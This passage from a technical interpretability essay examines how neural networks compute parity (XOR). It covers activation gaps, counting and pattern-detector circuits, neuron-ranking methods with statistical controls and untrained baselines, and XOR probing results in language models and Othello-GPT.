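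The alternating output weights cancel the alternating signs, so every neuron's contribution is positive and the total is 1. As n grows, this total is spread over more neurons, and the largest gap falls roughly as 0.8/√n, from 0.5 for three bits to 0.27 for nine and 0.08 for 101. For nine bits, the smallest gaps are 1/256, or about 0.004. The circuit computes parity exactly at every length, so small gaps don't show that a layer computes it badly.

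ReLU neurons do not switch cleanly between 0 and 1, but they can count too. If s is the number of ones, then

s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A neuron that computes ReLU(s) can supply the term s, and it has a gap of zero. The gaps of the other two neurons are −¼ and ¼. In Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, a proof along these lines shows that n ReLU neurons are enough for n bits.

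The neuron ReLU(s − 2) has the same incoming weights and bias as the detector d₁₁₁, so its activations alone cannot show whether it belongs to a counting circuit or to a set of pattern detectors. That depends on the other neurons and the output weights. Neuron 20 is ambiguous in the same way. It does not activate on even patterns, so it cannot be c₁ or c₂, but it could be the last neuron in a counting circuit.

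### Combining the bits two at a time

A deeper network can chain two-bit XORs, as in the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), where 3(n − 1) neurons are enough when n is a power of two. For three bits, the network first computes t = L ⊕ C (⊕ stands for XOR) and then t ⊕ R, using the two-neuron circuit each time:

- p₁ = ReLU(L + C) and p₂ = ReLU(L + C − 1), which give t = p₁ − 2p₂
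- q₁ = ReLU(t + R) and q₂ = ReLU(t + R − 1), which give the output q₁ − 2q₂

The neurons p₁ and p₂ do not depend on the right bit, so their gaps are zero, and so is the gap of t. The neuron q₁ adds two numbers with zero gap and never clips a negative value, so its gap is also zero. Only q₂ has a nonzero gap. It fires on 011 and 101, two of the four even patterns, and its gap is −½.

Three of the four neurons have no gap for three-bit parity, even though p₁ and p₂ together have already computed the parity of two bits. For L ⊕ C, p₂ has a gap of −½.

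### Neurons that multiply

Some feed-forward layers use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums instead of applying a function to one. One such neuron can compute two-bit XOR. If both sums are x₁ − x₂, their product is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, which gives a gap of 1.

On three bits, the same kind of neuron has a gap of zero, because the product of two weighted sums has degree at most 2 and three-bit parity has degree 3. Adding more such neurons to the layer leaves the gap at zero, because the layer's gap is a weighted sum of theirs.

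When the output gap is zero, training also cannot reduce the average loss below what the model gets by giving each answer a probability of 50%. Any logit that favours the right answer on some patterns must favour the wrong answer by an equal total amount on others. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, penalises a confident wrong answer more than it rewards an equally confident right one, so the average loss is lowest when the logit is zero everywhere. A layer with a zero gap could still classify seven of the eight patterns correctly. For example, if s is the number of ones, the logit s(2 − s) is positive only when s = 1, so it gets only 111 wrong.

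Peri and colleagues observed this kind of failure in networks whose only nonlinear step is multiplying pairs of activations. They trained the networks on all the patterns of each length from 1 to 17 bits. Accuracy was perfect up to a length set by the number of layers, then fell straight to chance. A three-layer network can only compute polynomials up to degree four, however wide it is. Beyond four bits its output gap has to be zero, which explains why accuracy falls to chance and not to some intermediate level.

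Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared several types of neuron on parity. The networks were stacks of one to four feed-forward layers without attention, each 256 neurons wide, and the strings had up to 12 bits. GELU is a smooth version of the ReLU. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The table gives the longest string that each network solved, averaged over five random starts:

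| Type of neuron | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Product of two weighted sums | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Product of two sigmoids, A × B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| A × B together with A × (1 − B) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Oskin counted a length as solved if accuracy reached 75%, so the networks may not have computed parity exactly at these lengths. For products of plain weighted sums, each layer can at most double the polynomial's degree, which limits one to four layers to 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits respectively. The measured values match the first two limits and fall short of the others. One layer could in principle have met the 75% standard at three bits by getting seven of the eight patterns right. The cross-entropy argument probably explains why training did not find that solution.

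The degree limit doesn't apply to products of sigmoids because a sigmoid is not a polynomial. Suppose sigmoid A is close to 1 only when at least one bit is 1, and sigmoid B is close to 1 only when at least two are. Then A × (1 − B) is close to 1 when exactly one bit is 1. This neuron fires on three of the four odd patterns and on no even ones, so its gap is about ¾. By the swap argument, a ReLU neuron that reads the raw bits cannot fire this way.

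The counting circuit needs only eight ReLU neurons to compute parity on eight bits, and a GELU behaves almost like a ReLU when its weights are large. This contradicts Oskin's explanation for the GELU networks' limit of six or seven bits, which is that parity requires exponentially many neurons in a layer that only adds. In a second experiment with one layer, the limit stayed at six or seven whether the GELU networks had 16 neurons or 256, so training seems a likelier obstacle than capacity. Peri and colleagues reached the same conclusion for ReLU networks with 10 and 16 hidden neurons, which could represent parity on 10 and 16 bits but did not learn to, though the wider network did better.

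### Parity that attention has already computed

Attention can compute the parity of two bits before the feed-forward layer acts. For example, two attention heads can read the bits from a third position. One head gives nearly all its weight to ones if there are any. It writes 1 for a one and 0 for a zero, so its result is about 1 if either bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The other head does the same for zeros, so its result is about 1 if either bit is 0. The two results add up to about 2 on 01 and 10, and to 1 on 00 and 11.

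This sum already has a gap of 1 before the feed-forward layer. A neuron that computes ReLU(sum − 1) is a full parity neuron, but it only subtracts a constant. The gap is still 0.46 with less extreme weights, where each head gives its preferred bit only e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the other bit and ignores the third position.

One head would not be enough. Its result is a weighted average, a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums with one term for each position. Because the denominator is positive, the fraction exceeds a threshold θ exactly when the numerator minus θ times the denominator is positive. That difference is a constant plus one term for each bit, so the proof that no weighted sum and threshold can compute XOR applies to it. The proof does not extend to two heads because their denominators differ.

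The idea extends to three bits with one more head, which gives all three positions equal weight and so supplies the number of ones, s, up to a scale factor:

| s | Any ones? | Any zeros? | 2 − s + 2 × (any ones) − 2 × (any zeros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gap | ¼ | −¼ | 1 |

Each block in the Rule 150 model has four heads, so this circuit would fit if normalisation does not disturb it too much. In the second block, the circuit could supply the parity information missing from the first block's output, and neuron 20 could be a full parity neuron that only reads this information. Neuron 20's gap would then already be present before the ReLU.

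A model can also compute the XOR after attention. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) studied a two-head model on a task where the answer is the XOR of two unknown bits in a long string. They proved that, with high probability, each head finds one of the two bits after a single training step. The model's output is fixed in advance as minus the product of the two heads' results (with bits written as +1 and −1), so the multiplication computes the XOR. The heads only copy bits, and a copied bit has a gap of zero.

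### What trained networks learn

These constructions show what a network can do, but training may produce a different solution. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on parity with two to eight bits and found that the hidden units learned to count, a solution they had not thought of beforehand. In one run with four bits and four hidden units, training took 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen patterns. The number of active hidden units in the trained network equalled the number of zeros in the input rather than the number of ones. With four bits, the two counts are always both odd or both even, so the formula still applies. If the units were fully on or off, their gaps would be ⅛, −⅜, ⅜ and −⅛.

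Later studies have mostly used sparse parity, where the label depends on a few hidden bits and the rest of the string is random. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many types of network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. These included ReLU networks, small transformers and single neurons whose activation function rises and falls repeatedly, so that one neuron can represent parity. For each combination of settings in the main experiments, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy with a suitable learning rate. The transformers were less robust and needed larger batches. Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly.

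Barak and colleagues use a single ReLU neuron to explain how a network makes progress during the flat period. They write the bits as +1 and −1 and start every weight at the same value. The loss is minus the product of the neuron's activation and the label, which is +1 for even parity and −1 for odd. The average loss is half the neuron's activation gap, so training directly makes the gap more negative.

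The training signal for each weight is the average of label × bit over the inputs on which the neuron is active. If the bit is one of the k relevant ones, it cancels out of the parity, and the product is the parity of the other k − 1 bits. If the bit is irrelevant, the product is the parity of k + 1 bits. The signals are thus Fourier coefficients of the neuron's on-off pattern for sets of k − 1 and k + 1 bits. With equal starting weights, the coefficients for the smaller sets are larger, so the weights on the relevant bits receive a stronger signal. Barak and colleagues call this difference the Fourier gap, which is distinct from an activation gap. It explains how neurons come to depend on the relevant bits, but not whether they become pattern detectors or counting neurons.

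*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) states a common expectation that a network which has learned sparse parity should rely on relatively few neurons. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) measured how many neurons such networks rely on. They trained networks with one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 strings of 40 bits, where three of the bits determined the label. The networks first fitted the training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, and much later began to get the new ones right, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

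To find the neurons that mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights, as many as they could without changing any of the network's predictions. At the end of training, this left six neurons in three of the networks and eight in the other two. Detecting each pattern of three bits with its own neuron takes eight neurons, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a parity circuit with six. They therefore speculate that the networks may have learned one of these two circuits. None of the five networks could be reduced to four neurons, the size of a counting circuit that the researchers also describe.

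The neuron counts are weak evidence for pattern detectors because they do not show which patterns each neuron fires on. The networks also had no constant in their final sum, so they could not directly use Gray's version with only four detectors. Measuring the neurons' average activations on the eight patterns of the three relevant bits would be a much stronger test.

The six-neuron circuit also has two neurons whose contributions are negative. The other four detect the patterns of one parity, each with an activation of 1 and an output weight of 10. The two negative contributors have output weights of −1 and make the output negative on the patterns of the opposite parity. Each has an activation of 1 on two of those opposite patterns and 3 on one pattern that a detector recognises. Its mean activation is therefore 0.75 on the detectors' parity and 0.5 on the other, so its contribution is −¼,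 compared with 2.5 for each detector. Without these two neurons, the output on the opposite patterns would be zero, and the circuit could not classify them.

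## Searching for candidate neurons

The circuits above have known weights, so a researcher can calculate their neurons' gaps directly. In a trained model, the researcher has to measure every neuron in a layer before choosing which ones to study. Each feed-forward layer in Gray's model has 128 neurons. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 9,216 in each of its 26 layers.

### The procedure

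For the Rule 150 model, the search could go as follows:

1. Choose a feed-forward layer and a cell i. The model learns a separate encoding for every position, so a neuron may respond differently at another cell, and it is worth repeating the search at several of them.
2. Build rows in which cells i−1, i and i+1 take each of the eight patterns equally often, and fill the other 98 cells with random bits. Equal frequencies prevent the false gaps that unbalanced inputs cause.
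3. Run the model on these rows and record every neuron's pre-activation and activation at cell i.
4. For each neuron, work out the mean and standard deviation on each pattern. The means show which patterns it responds to, and the standard deviations show how much its activation varies with the rest of the row.
5. Compute the gap from the eight means, both before and after the ReLU.
6. Multiply the activation gap by the neuron's output weight.
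7. Rank the neurons by the size of this product, ignoring its sign.
8. Measure the top neurons again on new random rows.

In pseudocode, with v[n] for the output weight of neuron n:

```
measure(N):
    for each pattern p from 000 to 111:
        repeat N times:
            row = 101 random bits, with cells i-1, i, i+1 set to p
            run the model on row
            store pre-activation z and activation a of every neuron at cell i
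    for each neuron n:
        m[n,p], s[n,p] = mean and standard deviation of a, for each p
        gap[n] = (sum of m[n,p] over odd p - sum over even p) / 4
        score[n] = v[n] * gap[n]
    (compute the gap of z in the same way)

measure(N); keep the k neurons with the largest |score|
measure(N) again on new rows; report the new values for those k
```

For a neuron in the last block, the output weight is how much the logit rises when the neuron's activation rises by 1, ignoring the rescaling by normalisation. Multiplying the neuron's gap by this weight gives a result that doesn't depend on the neuron's scale, because a rescaling that enlarges the gap shrinks the output weight by the same factor. For a neuron in the first block, the output weight measures only the direct effect on the logit, not any effect through the second block.

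The last step is necessary because the top-ranked neuron is there partly by luck. Suppose no neuron in the layer has a real gap, but each neuron's activation varies with the rest of the row, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 rows per pattern, the standard error of each gap is about 0.08. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 128 measured gaps will typically be about 0.22, close to the ¼ of a real pattern detector. With 2,000 rows per pattern, the largest gap will typically be about 0.02. New rows remove this bias because they were not used to choose the neurons.

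In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used separate texts to select and test neurons whose activation rises with how story-like a text is. They selected the neurons on 13,530 texts labelled by a language model and tested them on 394 other texts labelled by humans. Disabling all the selected neurons together made the model's predictions worse, especially on story-like texts. The correlation between the drop in prediction quality and the story rating was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.65 in two larger models. For random sets of the same number of neurons, it averaged between −0.04 and 0.02. Two attention heads in GPT-2 had also passed the selection threshold, but disabling them gave a correlation of −0.01.

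### Other ways to rank neurons

The simplest alternative leaves out the output weight. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed ranking neurons by the difference between their mean activations on different classes. They called this "probeless" because it doesn't require training a classifier. With two classes, it ranks neurons by the absolute value of the gap. It scores each neuron separately, so it misses essential neurons with no gap, such as h₁ in the two-bit circuit.

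A later comparison, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023), gives the probeless formula without the absolute value. Omitting it would be a serious mistake for parity, because the middle neuron of the three-bit counting circuit would rank last, with a gap of −½, even though it contributes the most to the output.

Another method trains a linear probe to predict parity from all the layer's activations, then ranks neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. This can find h₁, because a probe that computes h₁ − 2h₂ gives h₁ a nonzero weight. But the probe may combine the neurons in a way that the model does not. A weighted sum of the eight pattern detectors can compute any three-bit rule, so a probe could read parity from them perfectly even if the model used them to compute Rule 30. The probe's weights also depend on scale, in the opposite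 direction from the gap, because a neuron with activations ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight.

When two neurons carry the same information, their ranking depends on how the researcher trains the probe. A lasso penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most weights to zero and may keep only one of the two neurons. A ridge penalty, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, tends to spread the weight across both.

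Sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, limits the probe to a small number k of neurons. The way accuracy rises with k can help show how the neurons encode parity. A full parity neuron gives 100% accuracy at k = 1. With one detector for each odd pattern, the best possible accuracy is 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% for k = 1 to 4. With the three on-or-off counting neurons, it is 75%, 87.5% and 100% for k = 1 to 3.

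Choosing the k neurons is difficult because a layer of 128 neurons has 8,128 pairs and more than ten million sets of four. A researcher could save time by first shortlisting the neurons with the largest gaps, but would then discard h₁ before training any probe.

Gradients can extend the search to neurons that act through later layers. The gradient of the logit with respect to a neuron's activation measures how fast the logit changes with that activation, including through later layers. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours, ranked neurons in Gemma-2-2B by this gradient multiplied by the difference in activation between two similar prompts. Transferring the differences for the top 100 neurons from one prompt to the other shifted the targeted logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. The gradient predicted the effect well for small numbers of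 neurons but overestimated it for larger numbers, as expected of a method that treats the network as locally linear.

For parity, a researcher also has to multiply the difference by the gradient for each pair of inputs before averaging over pairs. In the circuit that combines bits two at a time, changing t = L ⊕ C from 0 to 1 raises the output when the right bit is 0 and lowers it by the same amount when the right bit is 1, so these effects average to zero.

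In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) run a language model on a prompt and on an altered version of it. They multiply the change in each neuron's activation by its output weight for the decision of interest, instead of by a gradient. The neuron's score is the root mean square of this product over many prompts. If the alteration flips one bit, h₁ gets a high score because its activation changes by 1 every time. But the root mean square removes the sign of each change, so a neuron that copies a single bit can also get a high score.

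In their tests, the output weight made a clear difference. When they ranked neurons only by the change in activation, disabling the top 50 had less effect than disabling the top 10, because some of the extra neurons pushed the output in the opposite direction. On Qwen3-4B, disabling the top 10 neurons reduced the targeted logit difference by 56.2% with their output-weight score and by 40.7% with the best gradient method, but the gradient methods did better on a Llama model.

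### Experiments that compare the rankings

Antverg and Belinkov compared their neuron ranking with two others on 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, in nine languages. One of those two used the weights of a linear probe. The other used a Gaussian classifier, which assumes that activations follow a bell curve and adds the most useful neuron at each step. Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in a model's residual stream, not the hidden units of a feed-forward layer.

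They first measured how accurately a classifier could predict an attribute from only the top-ranked neurons. The Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking for large ones, while the probeless ranking was usually worse than both. But the accuracy depended heavily on the classifier. For many attributes, the Gaussian classifier did better with random neurons, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear classifier did with the top neurons of its own ranking. This accuracy is therefore a poor test of a ranking.

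Antverg and Belinkov then changed the model's top-ranked neurons and counted how often it produced the right word with the wrong attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in the second layer, this happened in 37% of cases with the probeless ranking, 29% with the linear and 25% with the Gaussian. The probeless ranking did best in most comparisons and usually needed fewer neurons. For English tense in the last layer, however, the linear ranking reached 51% with 60 neurons, while the probeless ranking reached 46% with 30.

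This test probably favours the probeless ranking. The intervention moves each selected neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and probeless selects the neurons with the largest difference. The intervention therefore moves those neurons further, whether or not the model relies on them more.

Fan and colleagues compared six rankings by how far they agree with one another. Overlap here is the number of neurons that two top lists share, divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over all the other methods. The table shows results for parts of speech in BERT, a language model from 2018, for the methods with both kinds of score:

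| Ranking | Probe accuracy, 30 neurons | Probe accuracy, 100 neurons | Average overlap with other rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 92% | 96% | 0.27 |
| Lasso probe | 93% | 96% | 0.24 |
| Ridge probe | 95% | 98% | 0.18 |
| Overlap of high activation with the concept | 91% | 95% | 0.16 |
| Random neurons | 81% | 92% | 0.02 |

A probe on 100 random neurons was nearly as accurate as one on the top 100 of any ranking, which confirms that probe accuracy is weak evidence of which neurons matter. Probeless had the highest average overlap with the other rankings. In one comparison, it shared 66% of its top neurons with a probe that combined the lasso and ridge penalties.

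Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a method would get a low agreement score if it found important neurons that other methods missed. This is a particular concern for parity. Their results for random neurons suggest that information about parts of speech is spread over many neurons, each somewhat useful alone. In a parity circuit, however, only methods that consider neurons jointly would include a neuron like h₁, so the better ranking would get a lower agreement score.

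### Comparing parity with the other 34 splits

A large gap shows that a neuron distinguishes odd from even patterns on average, but the neuron might distinguish other groups just as well. There are only 35 ways to divide eight patterns into two groups of four, so it is possible to check them all. Parity is one of these splits. Three others divide the patterns by the value of a single bit, and three by the parity of a pair of bits. The control is to compute the gap for all 35 splits from the same eight means.

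For a pattern detector, every split gives the same gap between group means, apart from the sign. If the neuron activates at 4 on 111 and 0 elsewhere, the group containing 111 always has a mean of 1 and the other group a mean of 0. A full parity neuron has a gap of 1 for parity, ½ for 16 of the other splits and 0 for the remaining 18.

The table also includes a ReLU neuron with arbitrary weights of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.7 on the left, centre and right bits, and a bias of −0.2. Its mean activation is 0.55 on odd patterns and 0.45 on even ones.

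| Neuron | Parity gap, ignoring sign | Largest gap for any split | Splits with a gap at least as large as parity's (including parity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 of 35 |
| 2 on two odd patterns, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 15 of 35 |
| Pattern detector, 4 on one odd pattern | 1 | 1 | 35 of 35 |
| Counting neuron, on for two or more ones | ½ | 1 | 17 of 35 |
| Arbitrary weights | 0.1 | 0.8 | 31 of 35 |

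If neuron 20 is a pattern detector, its gap of 1.00 is no more evidence for parity than for any of the other 34 splits.

The control tests whether a neuron's response is specific to parity, not whether the model uses the neuron to compute parity. The counting neuron in the table responds more strongly to whether there are at least two ones than to parity, yet it is essential to a circuit that computes parity exactly.

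The rank among the 35 splits also can't be treated as a probability, because the splits aren't equally likely to come first. A model that computes parity has to represent the individual bits, so some of its neurons will have large gaps for the single-bit splits. Even if all splits were equally likely to come first, parity would come first for about one neuron in 35, or three or four in a layer of 128.

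A common but misleading shortcut is to shuffle the odd and even labels among individual inputs instead of whole patterns. For example, suppose a detector is 1 on 111 and 0 elsewhere, with 1,000 inputs per pattern. Shuffling individual inputs produces gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.007, so the real gap of ¼ looks highly significant. But when whole patterns are shuffled, every split gives a gap of ¼.

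With more bits, a full check soon becomes impractical. There are 6,435 equal splits for four bits and about 300 million for five, so a researcher would have to compare parity with a random sample of splits.

### Searching untrained networks

The neuron with arbitrary weights has a gap even though it was never trained. A researcher can run the same search on untrained networks to find out how large a gap must be before training is needed to explain it.

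*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs this kind of baseline. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many regions at once.

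The paper's experiments show how much the baseline matters. In one, linear probes used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a similar test on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than this baseline. The other layers may still contain the information, since a random network can preserve much of what is already in its input, but a probe's success on them is not evidence that training put it there.

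To turn such a comparison into a test, the paper uses the formula

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The random networks should have the same shape, input coding and initial weight distribution as the trained one, because these details affect the gaps. For example, suppose the three bits are coded as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and a ReLU neuron has no bias. Flipping all three bits reverses the sign of its pre-activation, so the activations before and after the flip differ by exactly the original pre-activation, which is linear in the bits. The neuron's gap for three-bit parity is therefore zero, whatever its weights.

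For the Rule 150 model, a completely untrained network may be too weak a baseline. Before training, attention probably spreads its weight almost evenly over the 101 cells, so each neighbour contributes only about 1% of a head's output. The neurons could then have almost no gap because they receive so little information about the left and right bits. A trained layer full of general-purpose pattern detectors would easily beat this baseline.

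A stricter comparison keeps everything before the second feed-forward layer as trained and randomises only that layer's incoming weights and biases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists randomising one block among its possible baselines. This comparison would show whether neuron 20's gap is larger than the gaps of random neurons given the same inputs. If attention had already computed parity, random neurons might also have large gaps. If neuron 20's gap were then no larger than theirs, it would mean that the feed-forward layer did not create the parity information, but the model could still have it.

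### Correcting for the number of neurons

Picking the neuron with the largest gap means comparing many neurons, which increases the risk of a false finding. If each of 128 neurons has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about six will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0004. With the formula above, a test that compares a neuron with one neuron from each random network would need at least 2,559 random networks to reach that threshold.

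Comparing only the largest score in each network takes much less compute. The researcher finds the highest-scoring neuron in the trained layer and in each random layer, then puts these maximum scores into the formula. Because every layer is searched in the same way, the comparison already accounts for the 128 chances of finding a high score, and 19 random networks are enough to reach 5%. Trained and untrained activations may differ in size, so the score should not depend on scale. The correlation between activation and parity is one suitable score.

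The baseline has to cover everything the researcher searched. If neuron 20 was the best neuron from both models Gray examined, the fair comparison is with the best of the 256 neurons in two random layers. Gray reports neuron 20's means but no comparable figure from untrained or partly randomised networks, so it is unclear how unusual a gap of 1.00 is for a layer of this kind.

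## Parity signals in large language models

In the Rule 150 model, the inputs are bits, and training rewards the model for computing their XOR. Text has no fixed set of bits, and there is usually no obvious reason for a language model to compute parity. But a researcher can choose two yes-or-no properties (features) of a text, such as whether it contains the word "not" and whether it starts with a certain name, and treat them as bits. The definitions of XOR and the activation gap then apply as before.

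### XORs of unrelated features

In 2024, Sam Marks reported that linear probes could read XORs of this kind from Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. He used 3,000 sentences, each stating that a city was or was not in a certain country. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". At each sentence's final full stop, he recorded the 5,120 numbers in the residual stream partway through the model. He then trained probes on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest.

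The probe for "starts with Alice" XOR "contains not" was almost perfectly accurate, although this combination has no obvious use. Marks had run the experiment to refute another researcher's claim that the model would represent such XORs. He got the same result with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

A probe that outputs 1 whenever at least one feature is present matches the XOR on three of the four combinations, and it needs only the two separate features. An accuracy of 75% is therefore not evidence for an XOR. Two attempts to repeat the result barely beat this baseline or failed to beat it. On an unpublished model and a set of Amazon product reviews, a researcher could read each feature with over 90% accuracy, but their XOR with at most 75%. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, others got above 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.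 Like Marks's experiment, these attempts were reported informally online, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) repeats Marks's argument that readable XORs should make probes fail on new kinds of text. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a on texts where feature b is always absent. On those texts, a ⊕ b has the same value as a, so the probe can use either, but the two have opposite values when b is present. If both signals were equally strong, the probe would give them equal weight, and they would cancel out on texts that contain b.

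In practice, probes often work on new texts. In Marks's data, a probe trained to tell true from false on the "Alice:" sentences also worked on the "Bob:" sentences, although probes transferred less well from plain sentences to negated ones. A likely reason is that the XOR signal is weaker than the signals for the individual features. Suppose a moves the activations by 2 in one direction, a ⊕ b moves them by 1 in another, and the probe weights each direction by its strength. The probe's score is then 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 on the training texts and 2×2 − 1×1 = 3 on the new ones, so the sign is still right. This fits Marks's results for LLaMA-2-13B, where "not" and "Alice" lined up with the first and third largest directions of variation, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth.

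### How mixed neurons make XOR readable

To test whether any large stack of nonlinear layers produces XORs by chance, Marks shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but probes for their XOR no longer beat the 75% baseline. This suggests that training is responsible, though perhaps indirectly. The model might compute many combinations early on in case they are useful to later layers. Marks leaned towards another explanation, that the model computes other useful features that are weakly correlated with the combinations, and the probe adds up these weak signals.

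Newgas's work shows how training for a different purpose can make XOR readable. Newgas trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 100-bit inputs, each with exactly three bits equal to 1, so that a weighted sum of the neurons would give the AND of any two bits, which is 1 only when both are 1. There were too few neurons to have a separate one for each of the 4,950 pairs of bits.

In the trained layer, each neuron's incoming weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, with no visible pattern. For any two bits x₁ and x₂, there are therefore four kinds of neuron. With Newgas's typical values, multiplied by 20 to give whole numbers, and ignoring the other 98 bits, they are:

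- A = ReLU(1 + 2x₁ + 2x₂)
- B₁ = ReLU(1 + 2x₁ − 5x₂)
- B₂ = ReLU(1 − 5x₁ + 2x₂)
- C = ReLU(1 − 5x₁ − 5x₂)

| x₁ x₂ | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | AND = (A + C − B₁ − B₂)/5 | XOR = (B₁ + B₂ − 2C)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ | 1 |

Training rewarded only the ANDs, but the XOR can also be computed from the same activations. None of the neurons is dedicated to XOR, yet B₁ and B₂ each have a gap of 1, so a search by activation gap would select them. In Newgas's typical case, three quarters of the weights are positive, so a given neuron is of type B₁ or B₂ for three in eight pairs of bits and would look parity-selective for more than 1,800 pairs.

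The other bits add noise, which the final weighted sum reduces by averaging over many neurons of each kind. The method also works for three bits, where eight kinds of neuron are enough to compute any truth table, including three-bit parity. But Newgas notes that the error grows quickly with the number of bits.

Newgas also suggests why probes might rely on single features. In this circuit, reading the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large as reading one bit, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either signal will tend to use the single bit.

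Newgas got a similar result when the incoming weights were left random and only the final sum was trainable, which seems to conflict with Marks's test on shuffled weights. The results may differ because only three bits were active at a time in Newgas's layer, so a single bit could easily switch a neuron on or off. A neuron that stays on for all four combinations, like neuron A, has no XOR gap. In a shuffled language model, two features may be too small a part of a neuron's input to switch it. In an informal test on networks with ten random ReLU layers, XOR was readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature, which fits this explanation.

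### How many XORs a model can hold

Marks also worried about how many signals a model would have to represent. If it represented the XOR of every pair of features, and then the XORs of those XORs, ten features would give 1,023 signals and twenty would give more than a million. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold a number of linearly readable features that grows exponentially with its number of neurons, which might seem to remove the problem.

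However, Newgas explains that this kind of storage relies on few features being active at once, and XORs don't meet that condition. Whenever at least one of the original features is active, half of all possible XORs are 1 (counting the XOR of no features, which is always 0).

A theorem by the mathematician Jürgen Forster implies that linear probes can read every possible XOR of n features only if the representation has at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, assuming all 2ⁿ combinations of the features can occur. LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 features. A language model surely represents more features than that, so it cannot make all their XORs linearly readable, though it might still do so for many pairs.

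Computing the XORs adds another constraint. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out that the next layer can take only as many weighted sums of the stored features as it has neurons.

### Which features count as basic

Whether a signal is an XOR can depend on how the researcher labels the data. In Marks's sentences, a statement is true when exactly one of two things holds: the city is in the named country, or the sentence contains "not". Truth is therefore the XOR of these two features. But whether the city is in the named country is also the XOR of truth and the presence of "not". A probe for this second XOR detects a simple fact about geography, which is useful for a language model to represent.

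The best-known example of this problem comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the list of earlier moves. Linear probes were poor at reading whether a disc was black or white, which suggested that the model stored the board in some nonlinear form. Neel Nanda and colleagues later trained probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these worked well. The three properties are related as follows:

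| Player to move | Disc | Is the disc white? | Is it White's turn? | Is it the opponent's disc? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | White | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White | Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the last three columns is the XOR of the other two, so which one looks like an XOR depends on which two are treated as the basic features. Ownership, for example, looks like an XOR if the basic features are colour and turn.

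A neuron's XOR gap also depends on how the data is labelled. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for the opponent's discs and 0 for the player's own, and all four combinations of colour and turn are equally common. Its XOR gap is 1 if the labels are colour and turn, but 0 if they are ownership and turn.

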